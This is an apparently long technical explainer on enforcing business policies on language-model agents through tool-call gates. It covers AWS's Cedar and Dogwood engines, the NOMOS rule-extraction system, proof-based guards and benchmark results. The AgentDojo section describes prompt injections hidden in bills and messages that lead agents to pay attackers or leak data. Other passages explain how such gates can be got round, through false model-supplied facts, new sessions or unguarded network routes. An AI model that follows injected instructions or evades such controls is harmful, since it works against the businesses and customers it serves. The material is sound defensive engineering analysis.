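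Faults in the test cause some of the remaining failures. Of the fifty airline tasks in the original τ-bench, 24 had known problems such as wrong answers or contradictory policies, according to the *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university project that ranks agents. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives that model, at a very high reasoning setting, a score of 51.6% on all fifty tasks. Princeton HAL gives it 67.7% with the faulty tasks removed. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set of tasks, so these faults do not explain their results. In March 2026, Sierra released a new version of the benchmark, which includes corrections to the airline, shop and telecoms tasks, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement.

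The new version also has a harder test, set at a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. GPT-5.5 had the best score Sierra reported on it, 37.4%, and solved only 20.6% of tasks in all four attempts. This test is closer to the situation of a large company whose rules nobody has collected in one place. Someone would have to find the rules and settle how they interact before writing gates for them.

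Better models should propose fewer forbidden changes for gates to block. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built their own gate from the same airline policy. The gate raised the success rate of a model with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54%, which independently supports Reddy and colleagues' result. It changed nothing for a model with 35 billion parameters, because that model rarely broke the policy. A business therefore can't tell from a model's size alone whether gates will raise its success rate.

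JevAct's airline results were mixed as well. Of the six models tested, four solved more tasks in all three runs with the checks in place, and two solved fewer. *Think Before You Act* reports that with Claude Opus 4.6, the system sent back only 0.08 proposals per conversation. At that rate, it would still send back about 800 proposals in 10,000 such conversations. Some would be false alarms, and real customers probably ask for forbidden things less often than customers in the benchmark do. But each correct rejection would prevent a change the airline had decided not to allow.

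## How Amazon's policy engine enforces a refund rule

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates in Python for one fictional airline. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a general-purpose engine called AgentCore Policy, and businesses that use it supply only the rules. It became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

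AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why AWS treats the model as untrusted and checks each tool call. Forcing the agent through a fixed sequence of steps would remove the flexibility that made the business want an agent. Having a person approve every action is unreliable because people who approve actions all day stop paying attention.

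### From tool call to decision

The shop's agent sends its tool calls to a gateway over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The gateway is the enforcement point, and it forwards a call to the refund tool only if the policy engine allows it.

AWS's *Policy Overview* uses a $450 refund as an example. The gateway receives a signed token that identifies the caller as "refund-agent", along with a tool call that contains an order number and the amount. It turns them into a request with four parts. The principal is the caller, as identified by the token. The action is the tool, here the refund function. The resource is the gateway itself, not the order or the customer's account. The context holds the arguments of the tool call, so any rule about a particular order or amount has to refer to the context.

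The engine checks this request against all the rules. AWS records every decision in its monitoring service, CloudWatch, where the shop's staff can review it.

A shop can also run the engine in a log-only mode, which records the engine's decisions but blocks nothing. A few weeks in this mode would have exposed a rule like Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate, which mostly blocked changes the agent should have made. Because the engine offers no protection during the trial, the shop would need some other check on refunds until it turned on enforcement.

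### The rule in Cedar

Customers write their rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed. Each rule either permits or forbids something. The shop's refund policy takes two rules, shown here with the gateway's long identifier shortened:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

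forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.daysSinceOrder > 90 };
```

The part in parentheses defines which requests the rule covers, and the "when" part adds a condition. The word "principal" on its own covers every caller with a valid token. If a shop's staff used the same tool, the shop would probably limit the rule to the agent's own user name.

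The second rule depends on the age of the order, so the tool call now has a third argument. A refund of $89 on a 30-day-old order becomes refund(1207, 89, 30).

AWS's own version of the rule adds 90 days to the order date in the tool call and compares the result with the current time. But AWS's *Schema constraints* limits the listed types for a tool's arguments to text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values, so the engine might reject a rule that treats an argument as a date. Giving the number of days since the order as a whole number avoids this problem.

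Three requests show how the rules combine.

| Request | Permit (under $500) | Forbid (over 90 days) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $89 on day 30 | applies | does not apply | allow |
| $620 on day 30 | does not apply | does not apply | deny |
| $89 on day 120 | applies | applies | deny |

The first request matches the permit rule but not the forbid rule, so the gateway passes it to the refund tool. The engine refuses the $620 refund because no rule permits it and Cedar denies requests by default. It refuses the third request even though the permit rule matches, because in Cedar one matching forbid overrides any number of permits.

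The two refusals look the same to the customer, but a new permit could reverse only one of them. Suppose a manager later adds a permit for refunds of up to $1,000 on damaged goods but forgets to include the damage condition. One matching permit is enough, so the $620 refund now goes through. The $89 refund on day 120 still fails, because a forbid overrides any permit. A limit that should have no exceptions is therefore safer as a forbid. Conijn (2026), in *Why Cedar Policies Matter for Your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, writes an expense limit as both a permit for amounts under $50 and a forbid for amounts of $50 or more, so that a mistaken permit elsewhere can't raise the limit.

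If the shop wants an exception to the 90-day limit, for example for faulty goods, it has to add an "unless" clause to the forbid policy itself. AWS points out that this clause only stops the forbid policy from applying in the stated cases. A separate permit policy still has to allow the refund.

The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, so several teams can add rules to the same engine without having to work out whose rule runs first.

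AgentCore Policy doesn't check what the agent tells the customer after a refusal. AWS has a separate product, Automated Reasoning checks, for checking answers.

### Tools the agent never sees

An agent normally starts by asking the gateway which tools it can use. The gateway evaluates the rules with the arguments left blank and removes from the list any tool that would be denied whatever the arguments were.

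Suppose the shop's order system also has a function that deletes customer accounts, and no rule permits it. The gateway leaves that function off the list. It keeps the refund function because the rule would allow some refunds, such as $89 on day 30.

A model could try to call a hidden tool if it guessed the tool's name or read it in a document, so AWS slightly overstates the case when it says that a model can't attempt to use a tool it doesn't know exists. The engine would still deny the call, so the shop's protection doesn't depend on keeping the name secret. Hiding the tool mainly keeps the agent from wasting steps on calls it will never be allowed to make.

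### A hands-on test

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (2026), a tutorial in Chinese, tested the engine on a refund tool with a rule that allowed only refunds under $1,000. The engine allowed $999.99 and refused $1,000 and $2,000. With an added rule forbidding refunds of $500 or more, it still allowed $499.99 but refused $750. In log-only mode, the $2,000 refund went through.

The engine also allowed a refund of minus $100, since minus 100 is less than 1,000. The tool in the test approved everything it received, but a real payment system might reject a negative refund or charge the customer. The permit should therefore also require an amount above zero.

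In the test, the tool's description declared the refund amount as a decimal, and a call with the amount 500 caused an evaluation error, while 500.0 worked. A customer entitled to a refund could have missed out because the model left off a decimal point. A shop can avoid this by declaring the amount as a whole number of cents.

Each call took about a second, whether the engine allowed or refused it. The tester didn't time the same calls without the engine, so it's unclear how much of that time the engine added.

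The tester sent about fifty requests from a script, with no agent involved. The test is decent evidence that the engine applies numerical limits exactly as written, but it provides little evidence about how often a real agent would attempt a forbidden refund or whether it would look for another way to make one.

### Proving things about rules

A company can check two rules by reading them, but it needs a better method for hundreds, and AWS's *Limitations* lists a maximum of 1,000 per engine. AWS's Cedar Analysis tool turns rules into mathematical formulas and proves facts about every possible request, while ordinary tests can only try some of them.

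It is far easier to prove what a Cedar rule will do than what a Python program will do, because Cedar is deliberately limited. It has no loops and can't change stored data, so each rule is a fixed combination of comparisons.

One of AWS's examples is a rule that permits refunds only if the customer's tier equals both "Gold" and "Platinum". The author meant "or" but wrote "and". Cedar Analysis treats the tier as an unknown and looks for a value that satisfies both comparisons. No value does, so the tool reports that the rule can never allow a refund.

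The opposite mistake, a rule that always grants permission, is more dangerous. Another rule permits a bulk discount if the customer orders at least 100 items, orders fewer than 100 items, or has Platinum status. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so every customer gets the discount and the Platinum condition has no effect.

One rule can also cancel another. In AWS's third example, a permit allows Gold customers refunds below $100, while a forbid blocks Gold and Platinum customers from refunds below $500. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they block every refund the permit was meant to allow, because a forbid overrides a permit. The forbid may have been intended for refunds above $500, with the comparison reversed by mistake.

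In one example, a shop gives a discount on orders of 50 or more items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only if the order also contains more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which did not qualify under the old rule, now gets the discount. Cedar Analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive, so a reviewer can ask whether anyone intended that before approving the change.

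AWS runs some of these checks automatically when a customer writes a rule or attaches a set of rules to a gateway, and rejects the set if it finds an error. In the Chinese test, the engine rejected a permit with no conditions unless the tester switched the check off. Customers can also describe a rule in English, which a language model translates into Cedar, and the same analysis checks the result.

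Cedar Analysis can prove that a rule contradicts itself or another rule, but it can't check whether the rule matches what the business wants. If the shop's policy allows 60 days and someone types 90, the rule is still consistent. So is a limit of "under 500" in a shop that means to allow refunds of exactly $500, or a rule that allows a negative refund. Someone who knows the business still has to check the numbers.

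### Who supplies the facts

The 90-day rule, as written above, relies on the model to supply the age of the order. Suppose a customer bought a jumper for $89 four months ago and tells the agent it was last month. The agent doesn't look up the order, or looks it up and miscounts, and sends refund(1207, 89, 30). The engine compares 30 with 90 and allows the refund. The engine has applied the rule correctly, but the shop has paid a refund 30 days after its deadline.

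Rules can use some information that doesn't come from the model. One example is the current time, which the service supplies, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. Another is the information in the caller's token, which a login system issues and signs cryptographically. Any change to the token's contents would invalidate the signature.

AWS illustrates the difference with a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, excluding limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from the token, so the model can't alter it, but the quantity and product types come from the model's tool call. AWS says the engine will reject unexpected values for these, and it would reject a quantity of 5. But it would miss a plausible error, such as the model leaving a limited-edition product in the order out of the list of product types. The exclusion then wouldn't apply,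 and the engine would approve the discount.

The model also supplies the refund amount, but this matters much less because the amount is an instruction. If the engine approves 89, the refund tool pays $89. The age of an order is a claim about the past, and the tool may pay the refund without ever using it. A business writing rules for an agent should sort every argument into instructions and claims, and get the claims from a source other than the model.

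Some arguments could be either instructions or claims, depending on what the tool does. If the discount tool creates a new order for 50 items, the quantity is an instruction, and the customer will receive 50 items. If the tool applies a discount to an existing order, the quantity is a claim about that order and may be wrong.

Many sensible refund rules depend on claims. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, gives the example of a policy that limits refunds to the original purchase price and to one per order. Brooker argues that a shop with this policy can calculate its possible losses without worrying about the latest prompt injection. That is right if the engine gets the price and the refund history from the shop's records. The two Cedar rules above use neither, so they would let the agent refund $499 on the $89 jumper.

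Putting the order date in the token would not help much. The login system issues the token when the customer or agent signs in, before anyone knows which order the conversation will be about.

The simplest solution is for the refund tool to look up the order date itself. The tool already has the order number, and the order database is the best source for the date. The agent then can't supply a wrong one. Conijn recommends keeping checks like this inside tools as a second line of defence, but warns against relying on them alone. The checks end up scattered across many programs in different languages, and a programmer tidying up the code can remove one by accident. These are minor worries for a shop with a single refund tool, but a bank with two hundred tools has more reason to keep its rules in one place.

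### Rules that use history

Cedar evaluates each request separately. If the agent requests five refunds of $450, each on an order less than 90 days old, the engine allows all five and the shop pays $2,250. In August 2026, AWS released a second open-source language, Dogwood, for rules about sequences of actions. Customers can use all their Cedar rules in Dogwood without rewriting them.

The engine keeps a record of each session, which is a series of calls that share an identifier. The record has three kinds of entry. A request entry records a call and its arguments. A response entry records that the tool finished successfully and what it returned. An error entry records that the engine denied the call or the tool failed. Dogwood rules can search these entries for past events.

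The operator "formerly" checks whether something happened earlier within a set time. AWS's example permits a bank transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up in the past hour. The same pattern solves the shop's problem with dates, if the order lookup returns the age of the order:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
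)
when { context.input.amount < 500 }
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"Shop___get_order"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.orderId: context.input.orderId,
      output.daysSinceOrder: context.input.daysSinceOrder
    }
};
```

The engine now allows a refund only if the shop's order system has returned the order number and age given in the refund request within the past hour. If the model gives the 120-day-old order's age as 30 days, no lookup matches and the engine denies the refund. If it gives the true age, the forbid rule blocks the refund. Both values have to match the same lookup, because otherwise the model could combine the old order's number with a newer order's age.

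This rule has to replace the original permit. If the shop kept both, the old one would still allow the refund with the false age, since one permit is enough. The shop also needs a rule that permits the lookup, because the engine denies by default and a denied lookup leaves no response to match.

The "since" operator checks that something has not happened since an earlier event. A shop could use it for refunds of $500 or more, which need a manager's approval. The rule would permit the refund if a manager approved one in the past hour and no refund has gone through since that approval. Each approval would therefore cover only one refund.

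AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example from share trading in which the engine permits a sale only if the approval tool returned "true" for the same stock and the same number of shares. A shop should match refunds to approvals in the same way, so that a manager who approves a $620 refund on one order hasn't also approved one on another. The approval tool has to get its answer from a person; otherwise the agent could approve its own refunds.

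The "count" operator counts matching events, so a rule can stop an agent after, say, three refunds. It can't check whether the events came from different people, so AWS warns that a rule requiring two approvals would accept two from the same manager.

The operator "sum" adds up a number from each matching event. This rule caps the shop's refunds at $1,000 per session:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
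  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (k: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: dollars
        } && tp(k)))) == paid
    && paid > 1000
};
```

The rule adds up all refund requests from the past 24 hours, including the current one, and forbids the current one if the total is over $1,000. The variable "k" marks each request's place in the history, so that two refunds of $450 count as two. If there are five requests for $450, the total is $450 after the first and $900 after the second. The third would bring it to $1,350, so the engine refuses it. The engine refuses the fourth and fifth for the same reason, and the shop pays $900 instead of $2,250.

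### Refunds sent at the same time

The rule adds up requests so that it counts refunds an agent sends at once, before any of them has finished. Adding up responses would count only the refunds that had already gone through. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that sums responses allows all three because there are no responses yet, while a rule that sums requests refuses the third.

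Summing requests has a smaller drawback. If the payment system fails halfway through a $450 refund and the agent tries again, the rule counts $900 although the customer has received at most $450. The agent may then reach the cap early and need a person's help, which is better than paying out too much.

One-time approvals seem to have the same weakness. AWS's pattern for them checks for completed actions, because a rule that checked for requests would count the current one and block it. An agent that sent two refunds at once could therefore use one approval for both, since neither refund would have finished when the engine evaluated the other. AWS tells developers to wait for an approval to finish before sending the action that depends on it, but that doesn't stop two actions from sharing the approval. The shop's refund tool itself should reject a second refund on the same order.

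Dogwood rules also lack one of Cedar's main advantages. Cedar Analysis can't handle conditions about past events, so nobody can prove, as AWS does for Cedar, that an edit to the $1,000 cap hasn't loosened it. InfoQ reports that this limitation is why AWS made a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A proof would have helped most here because the cap is much harder to read than "amount < 500". A shop is better off keeping as many of its limits as possible in plain Cedar and using Dogwood only for rules that depend on history.

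### Sessions, quotas and other routes

The record covers a single session, and a new session starts from zero. The program around the model would normally create the shop's sessions, so the model can't reset its own total, but a customer might be able to. If the shop starts a session for every chat, a customer who opens five chats and gets $450 in each collects $2,250, and no rule about a single session will detect this.

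Rules can look back at most 24 hours, even within one session. If a manager approves a refund on Friday evening, the approval will have expired by Monday. The limit also prevents rules from capping each customer's refunds per month. To enforce such a cap, the shop has to keep a running total in its own database and have the refund tool check it before paying.

AWS permits up to 25 history-based rules per engine and up to three history operators per rule. These limits are plenty for the shop, but they could constrain a company that wants to enforce a long procedure, because AWS's method for making an agent follow steps in order uses a separate rule for each link between consecutive steps.

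When a customer adds or edits a history-based rule, AWS ends the open sessions that depend on such rules, because their records no longer fit the new rules. The agent then has to start again with an empty history, so a shop that lowers its refund cap in the middle of the day also resets every running total to zero.

The engine also can't control calls that bypass the gateway. Brooker proposes running the agent in a sealed environment whose network settings block every other route, and AWS offers such an environment as AgentCore Runtime. The guarantee depends on these settings, which Brooker calls "old-school network security controls", as much as on Cedar. A shop that runs its agent on its own servers has to block the other routes itself.

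## How NOMOS turns a written policy into automatic checks

Most companies already have written rules in staff handbooks and policy pages. To enforce them with a policy engine, someone has to translate each sentence into code or a language such as Cedar. A language model can draft the translation, but it makes mistakes, and an engine enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi of the company Corners, published October 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts the rules and ordinary code checks them for faults.

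### The four passes

NOMOS runs once for each version of a policy, in four passes:

1. Parse splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. Extract gives each clause to a language model, which proposes candidate rules. No other pass uses a model.
3. Resolve checks every candidate with ordinary code, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Materialise writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

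Each rule the model proposes blocks certain tools under a condition that the model must choose from a fixed list. For the three businesses in τ²-bench, the customer-service test that Reddy and colleagues used, the list has 34 conditions, such as the ticket being basic economy. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some blocked exactly the case the policy allowed. The fixed list eliminated these errors. Because the model's output varies from run to run, NOMOS extracts the rules five times and keeps only those that a majority of runs produced.

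The model only matches policy sentences to conditions and tools. People still have to write the list of conditions and the code that tests each one. They also fill in two tables, one listing the tools that can clear each condition and the other listing the arguments each condition depends on. Before NOMOS could enforce the example shop's 90-day limit, someone would have to write a condition for orders more than 90 days old.

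Once the rules are in use, the gate takes its facts from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's statements. If a prompt injection causes the agent to wrongly conclude that the customer has agreed to a payment, the gate still checks the customer's messages for that agreement.

### A rule that locked everyone out

τ²-bench's retail policy tells the agent to begin by authenticating the customer, which means finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. Two of the blocked tools, find_user_id_by_email and find_user_id_by_name_zip, are the only ones that perform authentication.

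Suppose a customer gives an email address and asks to return a lamp. The agent calls find_user_id_by_email, but the gate blocks the call because the agent hasn't authenticated the customer yet. The agent tries the name and zip code instead, and the gate blocks that call for the same reason. As a result, the agent can't do anything for any customer.

NOMOS finds the fault with a static check, which examines the rule without running it. Let G be the set of tools the rule blocks and E the set of tools that can clear its condition. If G and E overlap, the rule blocks tools that could clear its condition, so the check removes E from G. Here E contains the two lookup tools. The repaired rule blocks ten other tools until one of the lookups has succeeded, which is what the policy meant.

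The check examines one rule at a time. If each of two rules blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other, both rules pass the check, but the agent gets stuck. Yu, Kim and Choi built such a pair from their own list of conditions, and NOMOS accepted it.

### Faults in the model's rules

The model generated 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. More than a third of the airline rules named real tools but had structural faults that kept them from working as written.

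| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Depends on an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Needs something no tool can provide | 5 | 0 |
| Demands the customer's approval for lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

Some of the rules the model wrote would have been a nuisance, such as one asking customers to approve a check on their flight's status. Others would have shut the service down, such as those requiring authentication, which the airline has no tools to perform.

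NOMOS produced only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. These low counts understate how well the model did, because most of the other candidates were duplicates that arose when NOMOS extracted each policy five times. It merged 42 duplicates for the airline and 45 for the retailer. It rejected 24 airline candidates and 2 retail candidates for structural faults, and another 3 airline candidates and 1 retail candidate because too few runs had produced them. The remaining faulty candidates were repairable and went on to the vote.

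To see what the checks prevented, Yu, Kim and Choi turned them all off and processed a second batch of candidates. This produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Eight of the airline rules and three of the retail rules, including the authentication rule, could not work.

A stronger model made far fewer of these mistakes but still made some. Six of its 91 airline candidates depended on an argument the tool didn't have. It also wrote an authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools. One rule like that is enough to stop the service, so a business would want the checks even with a model that rarely makes mistakes.

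### Running new rules over old conversations

A rule can be well formed and still contradict the policy it came from. A telecom policy told the agent always to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every static check because the tool and the condition both exist and fit together.

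NOMOS catches this kind of mistake with a replay test. It takes recorded conversations in which the agent completed its task without any rules in place, runs the new rules over the agent's tool calls, and counts how many calls each rule would have refused. A rule that would have refused nearly all of them is probably wrong.

The telecom rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), and NOMOS flags any rule that blocks 90% or more. The same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool that resumes a customer's phone line, so the business should drop the rule for payment requests and keep it for resuming lines. About half of the successful telecom conversations included a payment request, so the faulty rule would have caused problems almost immediately.

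The 90% threshold catches only rules that are wrong nearly all the time. On the airline recordings, the rules refused 5 of 6 bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes, and NOMOS flagged neither. Most of those refusals were defensible, because the agent had made several changes after a single "yes" from the customer and the rules require a new confirmation for each. But a rule that wrongly refused one legitimate request in five would also go unflagged, and someone would have to read the individual refusals to find it.

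Replay results are also easy to misinterpret. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule hospital policy into Cedar, then ran the rules over recordings of an agent that handles medical records. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 89, and the rules blocked all 89. They present this as evidence that the rules cover the policy well, but it could equally mean that the agent would never get any work done. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. They did not measure whether the agent could still finish its tasks under the rules.

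### Fewer violations, and fewer calls

Yu, Kim and Choi tested the finished rules on 250 airline conversations and 456 retail conversations, using an agent that ran on Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, because counting with NOMOS's own rules would have guaranteed a good score.

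| | Calls that changed records | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, without NOMOS | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline, with NOMOS | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, without NOMOS | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail, with NOMOS | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

With NOMOS, the airline agent changed records only a third as often, because the gate refused 226 attempts. The two airline percentages are therefore hard to compare, since an agent that hardly acted would also have few violations. Subtracting the violations from the total counts leaves 119 permitted changes without NOMOS and 113 with it, so nearly all the lost changes were forbidden. In retail, permitted changes rose from 423 to 542, probably because the agent now asked for confirmations it had been skipping.

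Missing confirmations caused 61% of the airline refusals and 84% of the retail ones, so the results depend on how strictly one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. The improvements are smaller under this reading but still large.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, one of which governs which card a refund may go to. NOMOS drew candidate rules from only 8 of the retail policy's 12 sections. A missing rule is harder to notice than a bad one because it never blocks anything, so neither the static checks nor the replay test can find it. Someone has to check the policy for sentences that have no rule.

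With NOMOS, the airline agent's success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, a gain that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 18.0 points). Its chance of succeeding three times out of three rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is less likely to be luck. Retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But 52 of the 239 retail successes without NOMOS had broken a rule, which the benchmark doesn't penalise. If only successes without a violation count, the retail rate rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, though it barely changed under the lenient reading of confirmation.

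Under the same ten airline rules, the success rate of Llama 3.3, an older open model, rose even more, from 22.8% to 46.8%. But it made only 28 changes in 250 conversations, down from 413, and its permitted changes fell from 54 to 26. Many airline tasks call for no change, so an agent that gives up after a refusal can score well on them. An airline would also care about the customers who were entitled to a change and didn't get one.

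A model can write good rules for a short policy without NOMOS's passes. Zhang and colleagues had a model write the 16 rules for their airline gate in a single attempt, and those rules gave the right answer on 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

### AgentDojo and prompt injection

The customers in τ²-bench openly ask for things they aren't allowed to have, while AgentDojo tests agents against outsiders who use prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated settings: a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office suite with email, a calendar and files. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and the injection is in something it reads while doing that task. The attacker might want money or private data. The first version has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal.

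The benchmark reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code computes all three, mostly by inspecting the simulated accounts and files after the agent finishes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

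AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote a one-page policy for each setting. The bank's policy became three rules. Money may go only to recipients the account holder has named or has dealt with before. A new password has to come from the account holder. The agent may not change anything unless the account holder has asked for a change.

| Setting | Attack success without NOMOS | With NOMOS | Benign utility without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
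|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

No attack succeeded at the bank, even though the agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of 288 cases, because the gate refused the call every time. The payment rule checks who would receive the money, not the wording of the message, so rephrasing the message doesn't help an attacker.

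The count of zero successful attacks leaves out some losses. In 8 of the 288 cases, the injection led the agent to pay someone the account holder had dealt with before. The money left the account, but the benchmark counted no successful attack because the written policy permits such payments and the attacker's goal was not met. With Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and cost $41,250 in simulated money.

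Four of the five attacks that succeeded in the travel setting only required the agent to recommend something to the user. The agent did this in its reply, without making a tool call, so the gate had nothing to check. A policy engine would have left the same gap at Air Canada.

In Slack, the protection made the agent nearly useless. A typical task there is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent learns the article's address by reading a message, which is also how it would learn an attacker's address. The rule allows only targets the user has named, so it blocks both. The bank has a milder version of this problem. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the recipient's account number appears only in the bill, the gate blocks the payment.

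The office rules had a fault that was much harder to notice than the authentication one. In an early version, the email rule checked an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument is named "recipients", so the rule never blocked an email. Several other office rules were inactive for similar reasons, and attacks succeeded about as often with the rules (7.7%) as without them (7.3%). NOMOS now compares the names and switches to a broader condition when they don't match.

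Yu, Kim and Choi knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, and they acknowledge that several clauses outside banking name what the attackers want. The AgentDojo results are good evidence that a few simple rules can stop many different injections, but weaker evidence of how well a company's existing handbook would work.

### Proving the code or testing it

Other systems have a model write policy code and then check the code more thoroughly. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, uses mathematical proof. One model call writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and another writes the conditions the function must satisfy. The system looks for ambiguities in the original request and can ask the user about them. It then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program that proves facts about Python code.

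Nagini proves statements of the form {P} f {Q}, which means that if P is true before the function f runs, Q is true afterwards. For the example shop, P could be that the amount and the order's age are positive. Q could be that the function has returned "deny" if the amount is $500 or more or the order is over 90 days old. The proof covers every possible refund, as Cedar Analysis does. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and rewrites the code.

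The proof covers the function but not the facts that go into it. VeriGuard uses a language model to read the agent's data and fill in the function's arguments, so it has the same weakness as an Amazon rule that relies on the agent to supply the age of an order.

It is also unclear how much the proof contributed to VeriGuard's results. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, the first draft of the policy code cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. Resolving ambiguities and testing the code then brought the rate to zero before the proof step. A proof might still matter for rare inputs that the benchmark doesn't include.

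*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at IBM that relies on tests instead. A model matches sentences in the policy to tools and invents examples of requests that follow or break each rule. The system turns the examples into tests, and a model then writes the guard code and rewrites it until it passes or the system runs out of attempts.

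A model also invents the examples, so if it misunderstands a sentence in the policy, the tests and the code can share the mistake and the code will pass. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore wrote 61 tests by hand. The fully automatic system passed 75% of them on average, and a version in which people matched the policy's sentences to the tools passed 82%. In the automatic version, GPT-4o did the matching and missed nearly a quarter of the relevant passages.

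Even though they were imperfect, the guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. The agent's chance of succeeding ten times out of ten rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Reminding the model of the policy before each action raised the ten-out-of-ten figure only to 27.3%. These results partly answer whether a better prompt would do as much as a set of gates, a question Reddy and colleagues left open.

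In the newer *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove that the engine allows a call only if the policy permits it. The engine takes its facts from the business's database, which avoids VeriGuard's problem with arguments. On τ²-bench, small models made at least 33 forbidden changes without LEANGUARD and none with it. A model drafted the rules, but people reviewed and corrected them by hand, because the proof guarantees only that the engine follows the rules it is given.

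### Verified rules that misread the policy

One of NOMOS's ten airline rules comes from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The model matched the sentence to the basic economy condition and to the tool that updates flights. The rule passed every check because the tool exists, the condition suits the tool, and no other rule conflicts with this one. But the same tool moves passengers to a different cabin, and another part of the policy lets basic economy customers change cabins if they keep their flights. The rule blocked at least four upgrades that the airline allows.

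The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so the count of 234 violations includes 10 cabin changes that broke no other rule. Yu, Kim and Choi found the mistake only after having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review the refusals and then checking the disputed ones against the policy. Comparing the machine's rules with the hand-written ones would not have exposed it, because both sets of rules applied one sentence of the policy without the other.

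*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. A musician shares an album through an app and sets the rule that band members may download any track. A model could write this as a check that the user's role is "band member", which would let members of every band on the app download the tracks. The model's rule is valid Cedar, and no later check can show that it is wrong, because those checks use only people's roles and not which band each person belongs to.

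AutoCedar deals with this by settling what the requirements mean before a model writes the policy. It breaks them into small statements, each tied to its source sentence, and a reviewer approves them one at a time. It also raises questions about gaps, such as whether a list of permitted cases is complete. From the approved statements it calculates what the policy must allow and what it must not allow, and Cedar's analysis tools check the model's policy against both. On 200 test cases, 178 of the resulting policies matched a reference policy exactly, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policies directly. The reviewer can be a person or another model, and another model could misread a source sentence in the same way as the first model.

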